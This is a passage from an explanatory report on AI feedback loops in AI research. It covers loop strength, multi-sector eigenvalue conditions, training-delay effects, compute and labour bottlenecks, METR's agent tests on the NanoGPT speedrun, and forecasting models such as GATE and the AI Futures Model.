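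The equation can still be useful for the years before its impossible end point. With a loop strength of 1.2, the first 17 doublings take 7.0 years and raise algorithmic efficiency about 131,000-fold. That increase is larger than the gap Forethought estimated between the compute needed to train the first AI that matches top humans and the compute a human uses to learn. The remaining doublings, infinite in number, all fall in the last nine months. A ceiling could therefore rule out nearly all of the doublings while changing only the end of the period. Near the ceiling, returns diminish more steeply, the loop strength drops below 1, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

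### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss AI improving AI often have one of these claims in mind and argue for another:

- AI contributes to AI research, so a feedback loop exists.
- Automating AI research would produce a large one-off speed-up.
- Once under way, the acceleration would sustain itself with outside inputs fixed.
- Growth would reach infinity in finite time.

Inconsistent use of the term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth to infinity, while Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use it for rapid progress, whether or not it accelerates.

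A feedback loop exists whenever the loop strength, k, is above 0, for instance if an AI tool saves a researcher an hour a week. Most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way. Full automation is a much stronger condition, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. I. J. Good assumed something like this in his 1965 argument, which also required k to be above 1.

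Automation can still speed up research a great deal when the loop strength is below 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) has been doubling once a year, automation suddenly makes it grow ten times as fast, and outside inputs then stay fixed. With a loop strength of 0.7 and β still at 1, growth begins to slow at once, but A still doubles more than five times in the first year. Growth takes over four years to fall back to its old rate, and by then A has risen about 2,200-fold.

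With a fivefold jump instead of a tenfold one, the first year brings 3.4 doublings, or 3.4 years of progress at the old pace. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar figure from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The note's model gave 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with r set to 0.7 and no growth in compute. Such results depend heavily on the size of the initial jump, which would be smaller if AI had already taken over most of the research in the preceding months, because much of the speed-up would have happened before full automation.

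The feedback also has a lasting effect if outside inputs keep growing. Suppose they would make A grow by 10% a year without feedback. With a loop strength of 0.7, this growth produces a further 7% through AI's help with research, which produces another 4.9%, and so on. The total is

10% × 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 33% a year.

A loop strength of 0.5 would double the growth rate, and a strength of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. At 1 or above, the series has no finite sum, and growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

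Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* uses this multiplier to estimate the effect of automation when progress doesn't accelerate by itself. Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with the underlying point. The calculation also accounts for faster growth in research capacity after automation. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but the number of AI researchers grows as fast as the compute to run them, and larger training runs also make each one more productive. With Davidson's best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the other half, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. The calculator assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate after automation, so slower compute growth would reduce the speed-up.

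Speed-ups of this size could matter as much as acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI research running ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. Society would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year, even though the shape of the curve hadn't changed.

Self-sustaining acceleration may not last. The exponents in the Jones law are held constant only for convenience, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change over time. In their rough calibration, the loop strength is currently below 1 but rising. If it passed 1 and then fell back below it, the result would be a spurt of growth.

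Whether growth reaches infinity depends partly on what a forecaster measures. Engineers measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI stops making mistakes on some kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord considers METR's time horizon a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

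Claims about acceleration depend even more on the choice of measure. A singularity is harder to create or remove by changing the scale, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

### Several loops at once

A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself may still do so in combination with other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Its feedback matrix is a table of how strongly each sector's progress affects every sector, including itself. In the paper's model, growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

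A made-up example with two sectors shows what this number means. Each entry is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when AI's research benefits from software or chips that are one per cent better.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Gain in chip technology | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Software's effect on itself is 0.7 and chip technology's effect on itself is 0.6, so neither would accelerate alone. But if both improve by 1%, software then gains 0.7% from itself and 0.4% from chips, for a total of 1.1%. Chip technology gains 0.5% from software and 0.6% from itself, which is also 1.1%. Each round of gains is therefore 1.1 times as large as the one before. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects, and it plays the same role as loop strength in a single loop.

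The gains in the two sectors don't have to start out equal. If software alone improves by 1% at first, the first round of feedback brings gains of 0.7% in software and 0.5% in chips, and the second brings 0.69% and 0.65%. The third brings about 0.74% in each, and every later round is about 1.1 times as large as the one before. Someone who watched only software in the first round would see the gain shrink from 1% to 0.7% and wrongly conclude that the feedback was dying out.

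For any two sectors, the largest eigenvalue is

(a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + b × c),

where a and d are the sectors' effects on themselves, and b and c their effects on each other. With the numbers in the table, this is 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.1. The effects on each other enter only as a product, because an improvement has to travel from software to chips and back before it helps software again. If better chips did nothing for software research, the product would be 0 and the largest eigenvalue would be 0.7, however much software helped chip design.

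Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a simpler rule and add up the r values of the loops. This is correct if an improvement in either technology increases the AI labour available to both sectors by the same proportion, for example because better chips and better software both allow more AI researchers to run. In the table, the links between sectors are weaker than that rule assumes, so adding 0.7 and 0.6 gives 1.3 instead of the true value of 1.1.

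The same three authors give a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration. The chance rises to about 75% with the chip-technology loop and 90% with chip production as well. These are rough judgments that leave aside any human decision to slow down. The authors also warn that every loop could be weaker than they expect if extra intelligence does little for research because of experiments or other bottlenecks.

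The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, and simulated growth reached a singularity within six years. A little automation outside software can have a large effect because it strengthens the feedback paths that lead back to software.

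*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same kind of eigenvalue condition to a network of competing laboratories that share tools, staff and ideas. It finds that their combined progress can sustain itself even if no single laboratory could sustain its own progress alone.

An eigenvalue above 1 doesn't show how soon the acceleration would become noticeable. A round of feedback through chip factories takes much longer than one through software, so two networks with the same eigenvalue can accelerate at very different rates.

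### The time it takes to go round

The equations so far leave out the time it takes to train a new model. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

In this example, the loop strength is again 1.2, but developers release a new model every three months. Research proceeds at the speed the current model allows until the next release, which includes all the improvements found in the meantime. The table compares algorithmic efficiency in this case and in the continuous case, starting from 1 in both.

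| Time since the start | Continuous feedback | New model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 years | 12 | 8.5 |
| 5 years | 183 | 68 |
| 7 years | 137,000 | 1,600 |
| 7.75 years | infinite | 9,400 |

The delay hardly matters in the first year, but by the seventh it has reduced the total gain by a factor of more than 80. The delayed version is still finite when the continuous one reaches infinity, and it always stays finite, because only a limited number of releases fit into any period (31 in 7.75 years) and each adds a finite amount. Ord points out that this argument applies to any fixed generation time and any growth law, however steep. It also applies if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even one second.

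Growth in the delayed version still accelerates. From about the eighth year, every new model has more than twice the algorithmic efficiency of the last, so the doubling time drops below three months while the generation time stays the same. Once A is large, each release multiplies the logarithm of A by roughly 1.2. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and A grows double exponentially. A eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but always remains finite.

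Under the power law in the continuous equation, the growth rate cannot keep rising without producing a singularity. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and anything higher gives a singularity. Other continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A × log A, allow accelerating growth without a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. With delays, it becomes the normal result. Ord illustrates the difference with an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard power law, such acceleration would mean that the measure was heading for a singularity, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach one.

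Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and take one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

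Shorter and shorter rounds of improvement don't always lead to a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into a given period. Ord shows that there is then no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the times shrink slightly faster, with the nth round taking 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and A reaches infinity within it even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. The size of each improvement therefore matters little, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

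Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and a model that only rewrote its scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. AI could shorten the slower loops considerably, though each probably has some minimum length.

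This is also a reason not to take the six-year singularity of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues as a date for unlimited progress. Their growth model is the kind Ord examines, in which feedback has no minimum delay. His argument suggests that the later stages would take longer. It is compatible with their finding that growth can accelerate, because a delay doesn't change the threshold for acceleration.

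How much longer depends on details that the three-month example simplifies. Developers improve fine-tuning and scaffolds between major releases, so some gains arrive sooner than the table assumes. If these improvements contribute a lot to research, actual progress is closer to the continuous version.

Ord sketches one course that progress could take. It begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time, or the length of each round of improvement, falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. For example, if every round improves AI by 20%, shortening the rounds from a year to a month would make AI improve almost ninefold a year instead of by 20%. On a logarithmic chart, the growth would appear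 as a straight line, an upward bend and then a much steeper straight line. A forecaster who extended the first line would predict far too little progress, but fitting an accelerating curve to the bend would predict too much.

A measured loop strength above 1 would not show how far the acceleration will go, since later changes in returns or generation time could end it or speed it up. Ord therefore recommends tracking generation times directly. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

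## What limits the feedback

As AI improves, it speeds up some parts of research more than others, and the slower parts begin to limit how fast the research goes. The feedback loop can then weaken while AI is still improving, because the added ability speeds up work that was no longer delaying the research.

### Work that only people can do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the largest speed-up possible when only part of a job gets faster. Let f be the share of research time that goes to tasks AI can take over. If AI did those tasks instantly, the rest would still take 1 − f of the original time, so

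speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

In practice AI takes some time too. If it does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s).

| Share of work AI can do (f) | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law also shows how a loop can start strong and then fade. Suppose f is 0.9, returns to research are 1.2, and AI's speed at its tasks rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. When AI only matches people's speed, making it 1% faster raises research effort by 0.9%, so the loop strength is 1.08. Once AI is ten times as fast as people, its tasks take up less than half of the remaining time, and the loop strength falls to 0.57. At a hundred times as fast, it falls to 0.10.

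The usual objection to this limit is that f, the share of research work AI can do, will rise above 0.9. An increase to 0.99 would raise the maximum speedup tenfold, so a forecast depends heavily on how soon AI learns the remaining tasks. Laboratories can also change how they do research, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed process. For example, a laboratory with plenty of cheap AI labour might run many automated checks on a result instead of waiting for a senior researcher's opinion.

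*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as divided into tasks that only people can do and tasks that AI can do. It covers AI's ability to replace human thought but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to later work.

### Experiments that need chips

Even an AI that could do every research task might have to wait for experiments, because the software loop adds no chips. How much this matters depends on substitutability, which here means how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists often describe it with the constant-elasticity production function,

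R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is the labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with 1 − γ in place of f. When σ is 1, it is R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

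The table shows what extra labour does to research effort if compute stays fixed and γ is 0.5.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no ceiling |

The second row matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where even unlimited superintelligent labour speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. The rows give fairly similar values for a tenfold increase in labour, so ordinary growth in a laboratory's staff is a poor guide to the effect of a very large increase in AI labour.

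Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the software loop once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the usual test applies and r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only the labour input to research grows, so the loop strength is r × (1 − γ). If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and acceleration can continue only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is enough for an explosion.

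Even the middle case, where σ is 1, severely limits the feedback. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. That share would cut the loop strength to about a third of r, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Better algorithms might loosen the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubled both the number of experiments and the amount of AI labour, research effort would double whatever the value of σ. But this assumes researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same ability. If they need models close to the frontier, the efficiency gains go into making the test models better, and the number of experiments stays the same.

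Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, σ is the slope of the line when compute per employee is plotted against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales.

The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so a tenfold rise in wages relative to compute prices went with a roughly 380-fold rise in compute per employee, as if companies readily used compute in place of people. But they may have bought so much compute because their experiments had become larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, which replaces the amount of research compute with the number of experiments that compute could support at close to the size of the leading models. This time σ was −0.10, with a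 standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The opposite answers come from pricing the same purchases in two ways. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single arithmetic operation had fallen sharply relative to wages, so by that measure companies were substituting towards compute as it became cheaper. But the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages because leading models grew so quickly. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

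The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both results could be biased.

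Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. The most direct would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. In historical data, companies with more compute also tend to have more staff and larger models, and random budgets would separate the effect of compute from the effects of staff and model size. If researchers with small budgets did almost as well as the others, compute would be a weak constraint.

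One proposed experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If most did, researchers could do much of their work in small, cheap runs. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to see how much each contributed to past progress, since a software explosion would be less likely if most of it came from better data. The main obstacle is cost, because a test at frontier scale requires a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper options, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

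### Algorithms that need scale

Training compute could also limit the loop if the best algorithms help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the neural network behind most current language models. They removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published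 estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. If this trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to an early Transformer would contribute a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data would add a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every size would add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors would give a total of about 3,400. The first two, which depend on scale, would account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

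The extrapolation goes far beyond the models they trained, and better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But if the pattern holds, some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. A developer could train the same kind of Transformer on more compute each year without discovering anything, and its measured efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year until compute stopped growing.

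Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. With T frozen at 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but no one could benefit from them without more compute.

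This limit may be weaker than past progress suggests, because researchers had reason to look for algorithms that suit large scales. Training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year, so an idea that helped only in larger runs would soon become useful. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have looked for other kinds of improvement and found more of them. The 700-fold gain since 2019 in training a model to GPT-2's level gives some support to this argument, since the target was small and never changed. But part of that gain came from techniques that researchers had developed elsewhere.

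### When the easy gains run out

AI may also use up the improvements it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but can't reach above a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

q × e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − q) × e^(−uH).

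Here q is the share of apples within AI's reach, H and M are the amounts spent on people and AI, and u and v are the rates at which people and AI, respectively, find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose people would pick 63% of the apples on the tree for $1 million, while AI can reach only 30% of the apples but finds those ten times as fast per dollar. If each works alone on the same budget, AI picks more apples up to about $340,000, and people pick more beyond that. A laboratory that starts with AI should switch to people much earlier, after spending about $135,000, because from then on another dollar finds more apples if it goes to people.

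Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because the second copy can find only the same improvements as the first. Each new AI model therefore brings a one-off jump, after which progress returns to the pace people set. If models are released often, a series of these jumps could look like a smooth trend.

The feedback loop can still sustain itself if the improvements AI finds make its successor better at finding more. If a one-unit gain in ability leads to enough improvements for another 1.2 units, growth speeds up. If it leads to only 0.8, growth dies away. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's current ability, which is hard to know before a better AI looks for them.

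One of Cunningham and Shetty's examples comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work on training a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes but did not consider them groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far agents could get in March 2026 range from about a week to around a month of professional work, because the evidence was loose.

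*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) measures an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. An earlier METR note (2026) lists four recent records credited to AI agents.

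To estimate the cost of people's improvements, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. With an estimate for other records, METR arrived at around 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This leaves out much of the thinking behind the ideas, and one contributor estimated he had spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion.

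Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Newer models kept improving as they spent thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending brought only about the same improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, compared with METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human work on the speedrun.

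These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, the horizons would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. At $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments took 70–90% of most budgets, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have made the final speed-up much larger. The test could also make agents look less useful than they are, because the starting record already contained some improvements found by AI, so some of the easy gains were already taken, and because METR did not test people and agents working together.

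METR found that people needed about the same effort for each 1% improvement as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, even though the easy gains were expected to run out. This would put β near 0 in the Jones law. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming rarer, but that better tools and intuition made up for it. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

### Progress in only some areas

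AI will probably improve some parts of training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If the second step becomes ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second step needed no compute, total compute would only halve.

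The feedback loop weakens as the second step becomes more efficient. At the start, making that step 1% more efficient improves the whole process by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, it improves the whole process by only 0.09%, because the first step uses nearly all the remaining compute. Acceleration then stops unless AI also learns to improve the first step.

A spurt can also end because little room for improvement is left. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, it can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as in making models cheaper to run. New network designs are harder to check because a proper test may require a large training run.

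AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grew slowly, because the loop needs only the abilities that help AI research. This might happen if there were plenty of automatically scored programming problems to train on but little data about less clearly defined jobs. Mathematics and software in general would probably benefit too, since their results are relatively easy to check.

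Such a gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built for narrow optimisation could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Those discoveries could quickly broaden what AI can do.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert brings several of these limits together in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. He accepts that AI models already help build their successors and expects very rapid progress in the near term. But he thinks friction will grow as companies add more agents and compute, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

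One of his reasons is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially when a developer has to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

He also expects large numbers of agents to duplicate each other's work, because copies of similar models have similar ideas. A researcher can benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks to give agents every day. He also doubts that company leaders would let AI use billions of dollars' worth of compute without human control.

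METR's test fits the first two points fairly well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of which rearranged the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he would have accepted about 70% of them.

Lambert's forecast is hard to test because he doesn't say which measure of progress should look linear. The limit on human direction would weaken if AI learned to choose research tasks, although Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

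The opposing view is that researchers will turn to work that needs less of whatever is scarce. Whitfill and Wu describe how better ideas and more careful design could reduce the need for compute by letting researchers run fewer and smaller experiments. The speedrun offers some evidence. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

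Research on small models can also matter for large ones. Muon, a training method that came out of the speedrun in October 2024, cut the contest's training time by 21%. According to Cunningham and Shetty, developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. But Muon's advantage was visible in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the most valuable algorithms may look unremarkable at that size, or even make performance worse, so researchers who relied on small experiments would discard them.

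## Forecasting models with feedback

Forecasts with feedback loops come from simulations that advance in small time steps. The AI available at each step determines how much research gets done, and that research determines the AI available at the next step. Because modellers are uncertain how strong these effects are, they usually run the simulation many times with values from ranges they find plausible, and report the median and spread of the results.

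Five models from 2023 to 2026 show how much a forecast depends on which feedback loops the modeller includes and which inputs follow a path chosen in advance.

### Models of the whole economy

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the oldest of the five, comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to get from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to doing all of them. His best guess was that an AI that could do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could do 20%. The simulation estimates how soon the largest training run would grow by that factor.

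*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents a model built around three production functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI. Their output in one step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, while workforce size and general productivity follow paths set outside the model. The model therefore includes the software loop, the chip-technology loop and an economic loop in which growth pays for more AI.

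The economic loop depends on Davidson's assumption that investors "wake up" to AI's potential at some point, after which spending on AI grows faster. He doesn't derive this spending from the profits investors could expect, which he considers a significant weakness. If AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might never raise enough money for the largest training runs, and takeoff would be slower. The model also leaves out the cost of data and the time workers would need to move to tasks AI can't yet do.

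With Davidson's best-guess settings, AI could do all cognitive work by about 2040. Varying the settings gave a median date of 2045, and a median of 3.6 years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

*GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, describes a model of similar breadth called Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output pays for more investment. The model includes some realistic limits on this loop. For example, the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and about 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

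AI does not appear in GATE as a researcher. Algorithmic efficiency, A, follows

(dA/dt)/A = θ × I^λ / A^φ,

where I is the money spent on software research, θ is a constant, and λ and φ set the returns to spending and the growing difficulty of improvements. AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, so that research budgets can grow. The paper defends this as simpler than tracking human and AI labour separately, and argues that money becomes a more relevant measure of research input as machines replace people. But an AI that suddenly became a brilliant researcher would not speed up progress in GATE until someone spent more on research.

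GATE also treats investment differently from Davidson's model. A planner chooses all spending to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, and so invests in AI long before AI earns any money. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that announced the model, reports that with the default settings about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, goes to AI development immediately. In a later article, Epoch AI gave the model's optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project.

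Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic. Two optional settings bring GATE closer to real markets. One makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches every task, and the other reduces the returns the planner sees, because real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. Epoch AI found that with the uncertainty setting alone, the economy could still reinvest over a fifth of its yearly output in AI.

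In GATE, the world also accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. With median settings, full automation comes in 2034. Epoch AI advises against reading these results as precise predictions. It warns in the model's documentation that the software can fail to find the best plan for some settings, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result survives. GATE is more useful for showing that the economic loop doesn't have to wait for revenue, because investors who expect large returns will spend before the returns arrive.

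### Software research after full automation

Both models keep running after AI has automated everything, but they were not meant to describe that period well. Davidson and Tom Houlden built a model of that period in 2025. It starts on the day AI can do all AI research and keeps compute fixed, so only the software loop operates.

Three quantities determine the result: the initial speedup in software progress from automation, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. The model doesn't predict a calendar date because it takes the arrival of full automation as an input.

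To estimate returns to research, Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They raised the estimate because better algorithms also make AI more capable, and expressed all the gains as an equivalent number of extra workers. That conversion is open to dispute, because an AI with better judgement may achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers could, and the rate used to convert capability into workers is a guess.

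### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues there released the AI Futures Model, which treats judgement as a separate skill. The model takes as given how the leading AI project's computing power and staff change over time. In the model, the project divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. The model calculates everything else about software progress in three stages.

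The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the project's entire coding staff. To estimate when this AI will arrive, the modellers start from METR's trend in time horizons and choose the horizon it would need. They let the trend slow if growth in compute and staff slows, and speed up as AI helps with the coding or if successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. By default, they count 100 times the labour as only 10 times as much, and the project still needs compute for experiments.

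In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the model, doubling research taste doubles the research effort from the same coders and chips, and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI first replaces the researchers who have the worst judgement, so the average rises only slowly. Progress speeds up once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.

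In the third stage, AI improves itself without human contributions until it reaches superintelligence, and then approaches the limits of intelligence. The model defines an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between it and the best humans is at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

By this stage, better coding adds little because the project lacks the compute to run more experiments. Whether progress accelerates without more compute therefore depends on taste. Let m be the percentage by which taste improves when effective compute rises by one per cent. With coding and compute fixed, research effort is proportional to A^m, and the Jones law gives

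(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(m−β).

Growth speeds up if m is greater than β, that is, if AI's judgement improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. The loop strength is m/β. The modellers call this acceleration a taste-only singularity, although in the model it ends at the limits of intelligence.

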